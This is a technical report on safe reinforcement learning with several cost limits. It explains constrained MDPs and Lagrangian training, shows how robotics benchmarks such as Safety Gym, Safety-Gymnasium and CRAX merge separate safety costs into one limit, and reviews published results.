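# Empirical results on safe reinforcement learning benchmarks with several cost limits

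## Rewards, costs and cost limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called a reward, after every action and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds other numbers, called costs, that measure unsafe behaviour, and the agent must keep their totals under set limits while still doing its task. A robot can do harm in more than one way, and to more than one person, so a realistic version of the problem has several limits that must all hold at once. Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated robots on a few shared benchmarks.

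### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along an office corridor that it shares with two people, Ana and Ben. At each step the robot reads its sensors and picks an action, such as speeding up or turning left. Its *policy* is the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a fresh start, say 1,000 steps long. The *reward* is 10 points per parcel. The robot also incurs a *cost* of 1 for every step it spends within half a metre of Ana, and a separate cost of 1 for every step within half a metre of Ben.

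Costs are kept separate from the reward because subtracting a penalty for each unsafe step would require choosing the size of that penalty. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argues that nobody can check before training which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. The range between the two can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a wide circle while staying inside a smaller safe area. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot ran up very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

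A cost limit also expresses, as a fixed penalty does not, that extra distance has little or no value once a robot is far enough from a person. But somebody still has to write the cost function, and half a metre may be the wrong distance for some people. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that limits only shift the difficulty from designing rewards to designing costs, but reply that people can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions.

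### The formal problem

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$ and $c_{i,t}$ for the $i$-th cost at that step. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The problem is then

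$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i\quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,k.$$

The corridor has $k=2$. If both limits are 25, the figure Ray and colleagues used, the robot may spend on average 25 steps in 1,000 too close to Ana and another 25 too close to Ben. Some authors, including Achiam and colleagues, discount later steps by multiplying the number at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a near miss at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start. Ray and colleagues count every step of the episode equally in the totals they report.

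A policy is *feasible* if it meets all $k$ limits. Adding a limit can shrink the set of feasible policies but never enlarge it, and the remaining set may not include a useful policy. In a narrow corridor, the robot might be able to meet Ana's limit by keeping to Ben's side, or Ben's limit by keeping to Ana's, but be unable to meet both unless it stops delivering parcels. Staying 20 under Ana's limit also gives the robot no extra allowance near Ben, whereas a merged cost, which adds the two counts, would allow that trade.

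### Limits on averages, episodes and steps

Each limit in a CMDP applies to the average cost over episodes. Suppose that over 100 episodes the robot has a cost of 5 near Ana in 90 of them and a cost of 200 in the other 10. The average is 24.5, so the policy meets its limit of 25, although the robot is near Ana for a fifth of the time in those 10 episodes.

Stricter versions exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways of writing a safety limit and how they relate. The differences that matter here, leaving out discounting, are these:

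| What the limit covers | Condition | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| The average episode | $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]\le d$ | At most 25 steps near Ana, averaged over many episodes |
| Most episodes | $P(\sum_t c_t>d)\le\varepsilon$ | More than 25 steps near Ana in at most one episode in twenty |
| Every episode | $P(\sum_t c_t\le d)=1$ | Never more than 25 steps near Ana in any episode |
| Every step | $P(c_t\le\xi)=1$ for all $t$ | With $\xi=0$, never near Ana at all |

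A limit on average cost only weakly constrains single episodes. Costs here are never negative, so if they average at most 25, at most a quarter of episodes can cost 100 or more. Wachi and colleagues prove a related result, that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. This guarantee is useful when the limit is 0.05, but it adds no information when the limit is 25, because a probability can never exceed 1.

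*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) builds a training method on an inequality that uses only the mean and standard deviation of the cost to bound how often episodes exceed the limit. Suppose the cost near Ana varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 5. To guarantee that at most one episode in twenty goes over 25, whatever the shape of the distribution, the average must be no higher than about 3.2. Requiring such a low average leaves fewer policies to choose from, and Wachi and colleagues note that the strictest limits usually lower the reward.

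Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, still describe a limit on average cost as the common version. They note that it is not equivalent to a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode, and that the usual algorithms for it do not generally guarantee the limit while the agent is learning. An agent that meets its limits at the end of training may therefore have broken them many times along the way. Those violations are harmless in a simulator but would not be if the agent were trained in a real corridor.

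### Training with a multiplier for each cost

A widely used family of training methods gives every cost its own adjustable price. The price of cost $i$ is its *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda_i$, and the agent trains on the combined score

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

Training updates the policy to raise this score and the multipliers to lower it. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) explains why this has the same solution as the original problem. If a policy breaks a limit, increasing the multiplier for that limit can lower the score without bound. The score of a policy that meets every limit is lowest when the multipliers are zero, where it equals the plain reward. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one that earns the most reward while meeting every limit.

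In practice the multipliers move in steps. After each round of training the program measures the average cost over recent episodes and applies the rule

$$\lambda_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda_i+\eta\,(J_{c_i}-d_i)\big)$$

with a step size $\eta$. A multiplier rises while its cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. Here are four rounds for the corridor robot, with $\eta=0.02$, both limits at 25 and both multipliers starting at zero. The costs and rewards are invented, but they are consistent: in each round the robot's behaviour is the best of the four at the multipliers then in force.

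| Round | Multipliers in force (Ana, Ben) | Reward | Cost near Ana | Cost near Ben | Multipliers afterwards (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 120 | 60 | 30 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.10 | 110 | 35 | 45 | 0.90, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90, 0.50 | 95 | 20 | 35 | 0.80, 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80, 0.70 | 90 | 24 | 22 | 0.78, 0.64 |

In round 1 the robot ignores both people. Ana's cost is 35 over the limit, so her multiplier rises by 0.02 × 35 = 0.70, while Ben's rises by only 0.10. In round 2 the robot avoids Ana by moving closer to Ben, because the penalty for being near him is still small, and Ben's cost rises from 30 to 45. His multiplier takes two more rounds to become large enough to correct this. By round 4 both costs are within their limits, and the robot delivers 9 parcels per episode instead of 12.

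As training continues, both multipliers keep falling because both costs are now under their limits. If the robot behaves the same way for one more round, the multipliers reach 0.76 and 0.58. The behaviour of round 3 then scores slightly better again (59.5 points against 59.0, after subtracting the costs weighted by their multipliers from the reward), so the robot goes back to it and Ben's cost returns to 35.

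This kind of oscillation is a known weakness of the rule. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) traces it to the way the multiplier accumulates past violations. The paper compares the rule with PID control, a variant that can also respond to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Neither rule was consistently better across eight simulated tasks, and which one did better depended on the task and the cost limit.

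The multiplier rule has to be combined with a method for improving the policy, and the benchmark papers mostly use one of two. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) limits how much the policy can change in one update, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) has a similar effect with a simpler calculation. With multipliers added, they are called TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, and much of the literature uses them as baselines.

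The multiplier's starting value and the way it is updated can affect both the agent's reward and whether it keeps to the cost limit. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used code library, gives a starting value of 0.001, a step size of 0.035 and a limit of 25. For an episode cost of 50, the plain rule would raise the multiplier by 0.875 in one update. SafePO passes the update through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step, so the first increase is only about 0.035. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, another library's guide, warns that a large starting value or step size can leave the agent with little reward, while smaller values may let it break the limit. When Achiam and colleagues started the multiplier at 1,000 in two simple tasks, the agent kept to the limit, but its reward could suffer badly.

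Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO), which instead solves a small problem at every update. Among policies close to the current one (the *trust region*), it looks for the one with the highest predicted reward that keeps every predicted cost within its limit. It computes the multipliers from scratch each time. The predictions are approximate, and when Ray and colleagues tested CPO on their benchmark, it failed to fully meet the limit in almost every environment, while the Lagrangian methods roughly met it.

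### The benchmarks, and what they need to show

Ray and colleagues at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019. In it, a simulated robot travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box among hazards such as fragile vases, no-go areas and moving objects. Safety Gym can report a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but Ray and colleagues used one merged cost and one limit in their experiments.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds and expands Safety Gym. It comes with more robots, camera input, tasks for several agents, and the SafePO library of 16 algorithms.

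Gu and colleagues introduced Safe multi-agent MuJoCo in 2021. It uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and divides one robot's body among several agents. The agents share a reward, but the formulation gives each agent its own costs and limits.

Results on all of these depend partly on chance, because a training run involves many random choices, such as the network's starting weights, the layout of each episode and the actions the policy tries. A *seed* is the number that fixes these choices, so the same program with a different seed gives a different run, and often a noticeably different policy. Ray and colleagues ran three seeds per environment, Gu and colleagues five, and Spoor and colleagues ten.

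Averages over seeds can mislead even with a single limit. On a button-pressing task with a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues report that PID control ended with a mean cost of 24.85 and a standard deviation of 8.39 over ten seeds. The mean is within the limit, but with that much spread, at least one run must have ended above 25. The mean and standard deviation don't show how many did, since they are consistent with one run or eight runs over the limit.

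Averages can hide more violations when there are separate limits. Suppose three seeds of the corridor robot end with costs of 20, 20 and 32 near Ana, and 32, 20 and 20 near Ben. Both averages are 24, but only the second run respects both people's limits. Averaging over episodes can also hide violations within a single run. A policy that picks a side of the corridor at random each episode, with a cost of 40 near one person and 0 near the other, averages 20 for each person but breaks one person's limit every time, if the limits apply to each episode.

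*Joint satisfaction* means that every limit holds in the same run or episode. The success rates for the separate limits do not determine how often this happens. If each of five limits holds in nine runs out of ten, all five may hold together in as many as nine runs or as few as five. Even a low average for every cost does not show whether all the limits held in a given run. Checking this requires the value of every cost in that run.

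## How the benchmarks record costs and merge them

Safety Gym calculates a separate cost for each type of hazard at every step, but Ray and colleagues published only the merged cost. Later suites mostly do the same, and some merge the costs earlier, in the task definition.

### From a touched vase to a published score

To build a Safety Gym task, a researcher picks a robot, a goal and any mix of five types of hazard. *Hazard areas* are circles on the floor that the robot can physically enter but should not. *Vases* are small blocks that it should not touch or move, and *pillars* are rigid obstacles. In button-pressing tasks, pressing a *wrong button* also counts as unsafe. *Gremlins* are moving objects, and the robot has to stay out of their way. (Ray and colleagues call the circles simply "hazards", a word that here covers all five types.)

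At each step, the simulator returns the reward and a dictionary with an entry named `cost_{kind}` for each kind of cost. By default, an entry is 1 if the unsafe event, such as touching a vase, happened at that step and 0 if it did not. The dictionary also has a merged entry called `cost`. Depending on the settings, this is either the sum of the other entries or a binary signal that equals 1 if any of them is above zero. The simulator sets no cost limits, which Ray and colleagues leave to the system's human designer.

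The costs are still separate at this stage, so a designer could set one limit for vases and another for hazard areas. In their experiments, however, Ray and colleagues use the yes-or-no cost and "fold all safety requirements into a single constraint", with a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps. The vase at step 400 therefore adds 1 to the episode's total, or nothing if the robot was already in a hazard area, and the total does not show that a vase was involved.

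For the summary tables, Ray and colleagues take the amount by which an agent's average cost exceeds 25, or zero if it doesn't, and divide it by the same amount for an agent trained with ordinary PPO, which ignores costs. If PPO averages 85 in some environment, an agent that averages 40 scores 15/60, or 0.25. They then average the scores over three seeds and up to 18 environments. Because no score can go below zero, a very safe run cannot offset an unsafe one. However, low cost of one kind can offset high cost of another, so an agent that never touches a vase can use the whole allowance in hazard areas.

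A single limit makes agents easier to rank. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that meets the limit above every agent that breaks it. With separate limits, one agent might break only the limit for vases and another only the limit for hazard areas, and ranking them would require deciding whether one failure is worse than the other.

How much merging matters also depends on the task. In Safety Gym's standard environments, these hazards carry a cost:

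| Task | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | Hazard areas | Hazard areas, vases |
| Push a box | Hazard areas | Hazard areas, pillars |
| Press buttons | Hazard areas, gremlins, wrong buttons | The same types, with more hazard areas and gremlins |

The easier goal task also contains a vase, and the easier pushing task a pillar, but the robot can hit either one at no cost. Each task comes with three robots, so 6 of the 18 environments have only one type of hazard that incurs a cost. Merging the costs loses no information in these environments, but success in them is no evidence that an agent can keep several limits. The same is true of four of the six environments that Ray and colleagues recommend for researchers with little computing power.

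### What a merged limit allows

Suppose a robot spends 20 steps of an episode in a hazard area and touches a vase during 5 of those steps. The yes-or-no cost is 20, because at least one violation occurred at each of 20 steps. The summed cost is 25, because the 5 steps with both violations count twice.

Suppose the designer wants at most 10 steps in hazard areas and at most 15 steps touching vases. Each row below gives a different policy's averages per episode.

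| Steps in hazard areas | Steps touching vases | Steps doing both | Yes-or-no cost | Sum | Meets both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0 | 25 | 25 | Yes |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 | No |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | No |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | No |

All five policies meet a limit of 25 on the yes-or-no cost, but only two do what the designer wants. The policy in the last row breaks both of the designer's limits. While the robot is in a hazard area, touching a vase adds no further cost, so training gives it no reason to avoid the vase. Using the sum fixes this, but the policies with 20 and 25 steps in hazard areas still meet a limit of 25 on the sum.

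Giving the two costs different weights does not solve the problem. Let $H$ and $V$ be the average numbers of steps in hazard areas and touching vases, and suppose the merged limit is

$$w_H H + w_V V \le m.$$

To accept the policy with $H=10$ and $V=15$, $m$ must be at least $10w_H+15w_V$. But then a policy that never touches a vase can spend

$$\frac{m}{w_H}\;\ge\;10+15\,\frac{w_V}{w_H}$$

steps in hazard areas, which is more than 10 for any positive weights. Setting $w_V$ to zero would hold hazard areas to 10 but leave vases with no limit at all.

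A merged limit can guarantee both separate limits if it is low enough. When every cost is 0 or 1, neither $H$ nor $V$ can exceed the merged cost, so a merged limit of 10 keeps both within bounds. (If touching a vase cost 3 per step, the guarantee would fail because the yes-or-no signal would still record only 1.) No higher merged limit works here, because a limit of 11 would allow 11 steps in hazard areas. However, a limit of 10 also rules out both acceptable policies in the table.

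Merging costs becomes more restrictive as the number of cost kinds grows. Suppose a designer replaces equal, separate limits on $k$ kinds of cost with one limit of the same size on their sum. The merged limit allows only $1/k!$ of the cost combinations that the separate limits allow, which is half for two kinds, a sixth for three and one in 120 for five. An agent may never come near most of the rejected combinations, so the loss of reward could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

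By the same reasoning, a published merged result also puts an upper bound on each kind of cost. If an agent averages 22 on the yes-or-no cost, each kind averaged at most 22, so the agent would also have met a separate limit of 25 for every kind. The result doesn't show whether it would have met limits of 10 and 15, or how much more reward it could have earned with a limit of 25 for each kind, which is looser than 25 for all of them together.

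Merging changes training as well. With a summed cost there is only one Lagrange multiplier, and the agent trains on

$$J_r-\lambda\,(H+V-25).$$

This amounts to penalizing hazard areas and vases with the same multiplier. If the robot touches too many vases, the multiplier rises, and the robot also learns to avoid hazard areas more, even if it was well within the intended limit there. With separate multipliers, only the penalty for touching vases would rise.

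A single number can show exactly whether every limit holds if it is calculated from the total of each cost rather than from each step. One way is to report the largest normalised cost, which is at most 1 exactly when every limit holds. In the example with 20 steps in hazard areas and 5 touching a vase, the normalised costs are 20/10 = 2 and 5/15 = 0.33, so the largest is 2 and there is a violation. Researchers have to record each cost separately to calculate this number.

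### Several costs in theory, one in the results

Ji and colleagues define Safety-Gymnasium's tasks as CMDPs with any number of costs, but their results tables have one cost column for each algorithm and a single limit of 25. The results for the eight tasks in which several agents control parts of one robot are reported the same way, although the definition of those tasks allows each agent several costs of its own.

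Many Safety-Gymnasium tasks have only one thing to limit. In the six single-agent velocity tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot moves faster than a set speed. But in a task called Safety Finger there are plainly three requirements. Two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and three joints of one forefinger must stay within restricted angles. With $\theta_2$, $\theta_3$ and $\theta_4$ for the joint angles, the cost is 1 at any step where

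$$\theta_2\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\;\text{ or }\;\theta_3\notin[22.5^\circ,67.5^\circ]\;\text{ or }\;\theta_4\notin[-10^\circ,10^\circ]$$

and 0 otherwise. Here the merging is part of the cost function itself. One joint a single degree out of range costs as much as all three at their extremes. If one joint of a real hand wore out faster than the others, its owner might want a lower limit for that joint, and would have to rewrite the cost function to get one.

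Recent work still uses the single limit. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) develop a method that penalises only the part of an episode's cost above the limit, and compare it with earlier methods on 22 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. They formulate the problem with a limit for each cost, but present their method for one constraint and call the extension to several "straightforward".

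Adding a limit is simple on paper, since each new one only adds a term to the training score. In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, however, Gronauer (2022) leaves multiple cost signals to future work and expects them to make training more complex. The invented corridor example shows one way this could happen, because the robot reduced its cost near Ana by moving closer to Ben. Only experiments with separate limits can show how often such problems occur in real training.

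### Bullet-Safety-Gym, GUARD and CRAX

Bullet-Safety-Gym has 16 environments built on PyBullet, a free physics simulator. Its formal problem is defined with a single cost function. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for running along an avenue and incurs costs for crossing either boundary and for going too fast. Both costs go into the same number, so a robot that speeds down the middle can end up with the same cost as one that keeps to the speed limit but drifts over the boundary.

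Gronauer uses different limits for different tasks. The limit is 25 for Run, 10 for most versions of a task with obstacles on the way to a goal, and 0.2 for a task in which the robot collects apples and avoids bombs. But no robot has to meet two of these limits at once. The same limit can also be stricter for one robot than for another. In Run, episodes last 250 steps for the ball-shaped robot and 1,000 for the four-legged one. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows the ball to be unsafe for a tenth of its episode and the four-legged robot for a fortieth.

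Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built GUARD on top of Safety Gym. It has 72 predefined tasks and some new hazards, including "ghosts", dangerous areas that slowly follow the robot. The formal problem again has several costs, and the Lagrangian method in GUARD's library has a multiplier for each. The 8 in `Goal_Point_8Ghosts` is the number of ghosts, not the number of cost limits. To test harder constraints, Zhao and colleagues replace eight stationary hazard areas with eight ghosts and report a single cost in both cases.

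GUARD's target cost is zero, the only value at which merging costs does not change what counts as success. Costs are never negative, so their total is zero only if each cost is zero. Zhao and colleagues report that current algorithms have difficulty reaching zero violations even with this target. When an agent misses the target in a task with several types of hazard, a merged cost does not show which type was responsible.

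The newest of the five suites is CRAX (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). It runs the whole simulation on a GPU and trains agents up to 200 times faster than comparable CPU-based suites. The formal problem has one cost and one limit, and an agent counts as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. Tomilin and colleagues also train one algorithm with limits of 15 and 35. Changing the limit makes the whole task stricter or looser, but it can't set a stricter limit for one hazard than for another.

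Several of CRAX's costs are weighted sums of quite different events. In the Pathway task, a robot walks along a path with danger zones on it, and its cost at each step is

$$c_t=\beta\sum_i \max_f\Big[\max\big(0,\,1-d_{f,i}/r_i\big)\Big]^2+c_{\text{fall}}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the robot fell}]$$

where $d_{f,i}$ is the distance from foot $f$ to the centre of zone $i$, and $r_i$ is the zone's radius. A foot halfway between the edge and the centre costs $\beta/4$. If $\beta$ were 1 and $c_{\text{fall}}$ were 10 (invented values), one fall would cost as much as 40 such steps.

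The designer has to choose this exchange rate before training, which brings back the difficulty that Ray and colleagues saw in subtracting costs from the reward. Separate limits would let the designer set one limit on falls and another on stepping into danger zones, without deciding how many missteps equal a fall.

Computing time is now a weaker reason for testing only one limit. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of experiments takes two weeks on one graphics processor, while the equivalent runs in Safety-Gymnasium would take nearly a year. Benchmark designers also do not seem to compete on the number of limits. Tomilin and colleagues compare CRAX with twenty other suites in a table that covers safety, hardware, physics and type of task, but not how many costs or limits each suite has.

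The main experiments on all five suites report one merged cost, or the only cost there is:

| Suite | Formal problem | How different hazards enter the cost | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Several costs, each with a limit | A separate signal for each kind, plus a merged cost | Yes-or-no merged cost, limit 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Several costs, each with a limit | Depends on the task; Safety Finger joins three joint limits with "or" | One cost, limit 25 |
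| Bullet-Safety-Gym | One cost, one limit | One signal; Run charges for speeding and for crossing a boundary | One cost, limit 0.2, 10 or 25 depending on the task |
| GUARD | Several costs, each with a limit | Task names specify one type of hazard and a number of objects | One cost, target zero |
| CRAX | One cost, one limit | Often a weighted sum over hazards and events | One cost, limit 25 |

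## Results when all hazards share one limit

An algorithm that cannot keep one merged cost under a limit is unlikely to keep five separate costs under theirs, so results with a single limit are the baseline for problems with several. The best-known results, from 2019, suggest that Lagrangian methods meet a single limit but lose a lot of reward, and that CPO does not meet it. Later tests support parts of this, but results depend heavily on the code, the tuning and the limit itself.

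### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms in all 18 Safety Gym environments. PPO and TRPO ignored costs, while PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO tried to keep the merged cost at or below 25. Reward scales differ between tasks, so they divided each agent's reward by PPO's reward in the same environment. The violation score is the agent's excess cost above 25 divided by PPO's excess cost above 25. The last column of the table gives the average cost per step over all of training, also relative to PPO.

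| Algorithm | Reward | Violation | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's reward, but also 59% of PPO's excess cost. The two Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess but lost between two thirds and three quarters of the reward. This surprised Ray and colleagues, one of whom, Joshua Achiam, had led the work on CPO. They suspect that approximation errors keep CPO from meeting the limit, and that their environments are harder than those in which CPO had done well.

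PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian lost more reward in environments with more hazards. PPO-Lagrangian obtained 0.354 of PPO's reward in the nine easier environments and 0.126 in the nine harder ones, while TRPO-Lagrangian's share fell from 0.509 to 0.153. Both methods still kept their violation scores below 0.04 at both difficulty levels.

The averages also include a complete failure. Doggo, the four-legged robot, has three controls on each leg and has to learn to walk before it can do anything else. It trained for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the two simpler robots. PPO-Lagrangian's reward with Doggo was 0.0 and its violation score was 0.021, so it met the limit, more or less, without doing the task. TRPO-Lagrangian did little better, with a reward of 0.054. CPO earned 0.552, but its excess cost was 1.065 times that of PPO, which had no limit to keep. (Plain TRPO, from which CPO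 takes its updates, scored 1.513, so the constraint did have some effect.)

Ordinary PPO learned to run with Doggo, and the Lagrangian methods earned a reasonable reward with Point, a simple robot that only turns and drives, so neither walking nor the cost limit was too hard alone. Ray and colleagues did not isolate why the combination fails. One plausible explanation is that the multiplier rises before the robot learns to walk. At that stage, moving earns almost no reward but incurs a cost whenever the robot stumbles into a hazard area, so standing still may become the best available behaviour. Excluding Doggo, the average reward is 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

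### Counting violations in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues report results for each task, so we can count how often each algorithm broke the limit. They divide each cost by the limit of 25, so any value above 1 is a violation. Besides the algorithms already mentioned, they tested RCPO and CPPO-PID, which also use multipliers, and PCPO, CUP and FOCOPS, which compute an improved policy and then project it back onto a permitted set. The table covers their 20 single-agent navigation tasks, in which a robot moves among hazards.

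| Algorithm | Tasks over the limit | Highest cost, as a multiple of the limit | Median reward (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 6 | 2.56 | 0.26 |
| CUP | 9 | 5.50 | 0.25 |
| CPPO-PID | 11 | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| PCPO | 11 | 2.87 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 12 | 2.77 | 0.66 |
| CPO | 12 | 4.01 | 0.57 |
| RCPO | 13 | 3.11 | 0.55 |
| FOCOPS | 13 | 4.49 | 0.30 |

The eight algorithms broke the limit in 87 of 160 cases. Some of these violations are tiny, such as PCPO's cost of 1.01 times the limit, but even without those up to 1.1 times the limit, PPO-Lagrangian has 6 violations, TRPO-Lagrangian 9 and CPO 10. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit most often, on 14 of 20 tasks, but on 6 of those 14 it earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward. It therefore met the limit and made some progress on 8 of the 20 tasks.

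(The table gives medians because PPO is a poor yardstick on some tasks. When the Point robot pushes a box, RCPO stays within the limit and earns 5.3 times as much as PPO, which presumably never learned the task properly.)

These counts look much worse than the Safety Gym averages, but most of the difference comes from the scoring. Applying Safety Gym's violation formula to the navigation results of Ji and colleagues gives about 0.05 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.07 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.13 for CPO. (The true figures may be somewhat higher, since the formula should apply to each run before averaging.) TRPO-Lagrangian therefore gets a score of 0.07 while breaking the limit on 12 tasks out of 20. The score is so low because PPO's own excess is enormous. When Doggo runs in a circle, PPO's cost is 33 times the limit, so TRPO-Lagrangian's cost of 1.37 times the limit adds only

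$$\frac{1.37-1}{33.14-1}\approx 0.01$$

to its total before averaging. The 0.018 that TRPO-Lagrangian scored in 2019 could hide many violations of this size.

On the six velocity tasks, where the only rule is a speed limit, the algorithms do much better. PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's cost by 98% and lost 45% of the reward. Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on these tasks. Their own table has four exceptions among 48 results:

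- TRPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid, at 2.38
- FOCOPS on Swimmer, at 1.30
- PPO-Lagrangian on Swimmer, at 1.11
- TRPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, at 1.01

The statement is true only of averages over all six tasks, where TRPO-Lagrangian averages 0.98. Its very low cost with the Ant robot offsets its cost with the Humanoid, which spends about 60 steps per episode over the speed limit. Averaging over tasks hides violations, just as merging the costs of different hazards does.

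The Humanoid result may also be due more to the code than to the algorithm. Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with two older libraries on ten tasks. In one of the older libraries, TRPO-Lagrangian kept its Humanoid cost to 0.79 while earning practically the same reward as in SafePO. On Point's easier goal task, SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit with a cost of 1.50, while OpenAI's original code met it with a cost of 0.77 and earned more reward. An algorithm's count of violations can therefore depend on its implementation and settings.

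### Near misses and tuning in CRAX

CRAX is fast enough to allow much more training, so Tomilin and colleagues ran each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Four of the methods have not appeared earlier in this report. PPOCost subtracts the cost from the reward. PPO-Sauté gives the agent its remaining cost allowance as an input. P3O increases a penalty while the agent is over the limit, and CRPO switches between updates that raise the reward and updates that lower the cost. The middle column below shows how many results would count as safe if a cost of up to 28 were acceptable.

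| Method | Below 25 (of 24) | At most 28 | Highest reward of all methods below 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 19 | 24 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| PPO, ignoring costs | 3 | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3. Most of the other failures of the first five methods are also very small, because an agent that can get more reward by taking more risks tends to settle close to its limit. A cost of 25.3 instead of 24.9 hardly matters in practice, but with several limits, each cost that settles this close is another chance to go slightly over. PPOCost and PPO-Sauté fail by much larger margins. PPOCost's costs reach 418 on the hardest pushing task, which supports the old argument against choosing a fixed penalty in advance.

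The 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods roughly meet a single limit therefore holds up well here, in new code and on some new tasks. Three of the 24 cases don't test this finding, since even PPO met the limit in them. PPO-Lagrangian still sacrifices a lot of reward. On the middle level of the goal task, it earned 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, far below the limit, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6. PPO earned only 30.0, so ignoring costs doesn't guarantee a high reward. FOCOPS did badly at locomotion, earning 228 on the easiest Humanoid speed task, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian.

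Some of these gaps come from settings unrelated to safety. PPO's clip setting, for example, controls how far one update can move the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on the easiest pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2 and its cost barely changed (24.6 to 24.9). This moved PPO-Lagrangian ahead of FOCOPS, which does not use the setting and had earned 50.3 in the same set of runs.

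All these agents receive readings such as distances to nearby hazards. When Tomilin and colleagues used camera images instead, every method they tried earned less reward and had more trouble keeping to the limit on the three tasks where learning worked. On the other five tasks, no method, including PPO, learned anything useful.

### Utility-constrained policies against OmniSafe

The largest recent gains come from Moghimi and Ávila Pires, whose utility-constrained policies (UCP) penalise only the cost above the limit. They compared UCP with seven baselines from the OmniSafe library on 16 navigation and six velocity tasks, with five training runs each. To make the comparison fairer, they searched over two learning settings for both UCP and the baselines, and turned on cost scaling for the baselines where it helped. They also tested an ordinary Lagrangian method built on UCP's learning algorithm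 (last column). Each cell gives the reward, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | UCP | OmniSafe PPO-Lagrangian | Best OmniSafe baseline within 25 | Lagrangian with UCP's learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, push a box, level 1 | 11.3 (9.4) | 0.4 (24.5) | 1.0 (16.4) | 13.9 (25.3) |
| Car, reach a goal, level 1 | 33.3 (11.0) | 14.8 (22.6) | 18.7 (18.4) | 36.7 (19.2) |
| Point, press buttons, level 1 | 13.4 (15.7) | 4.5 (23.2) | 10.6 (24.4) | 21.4 (29.8) |
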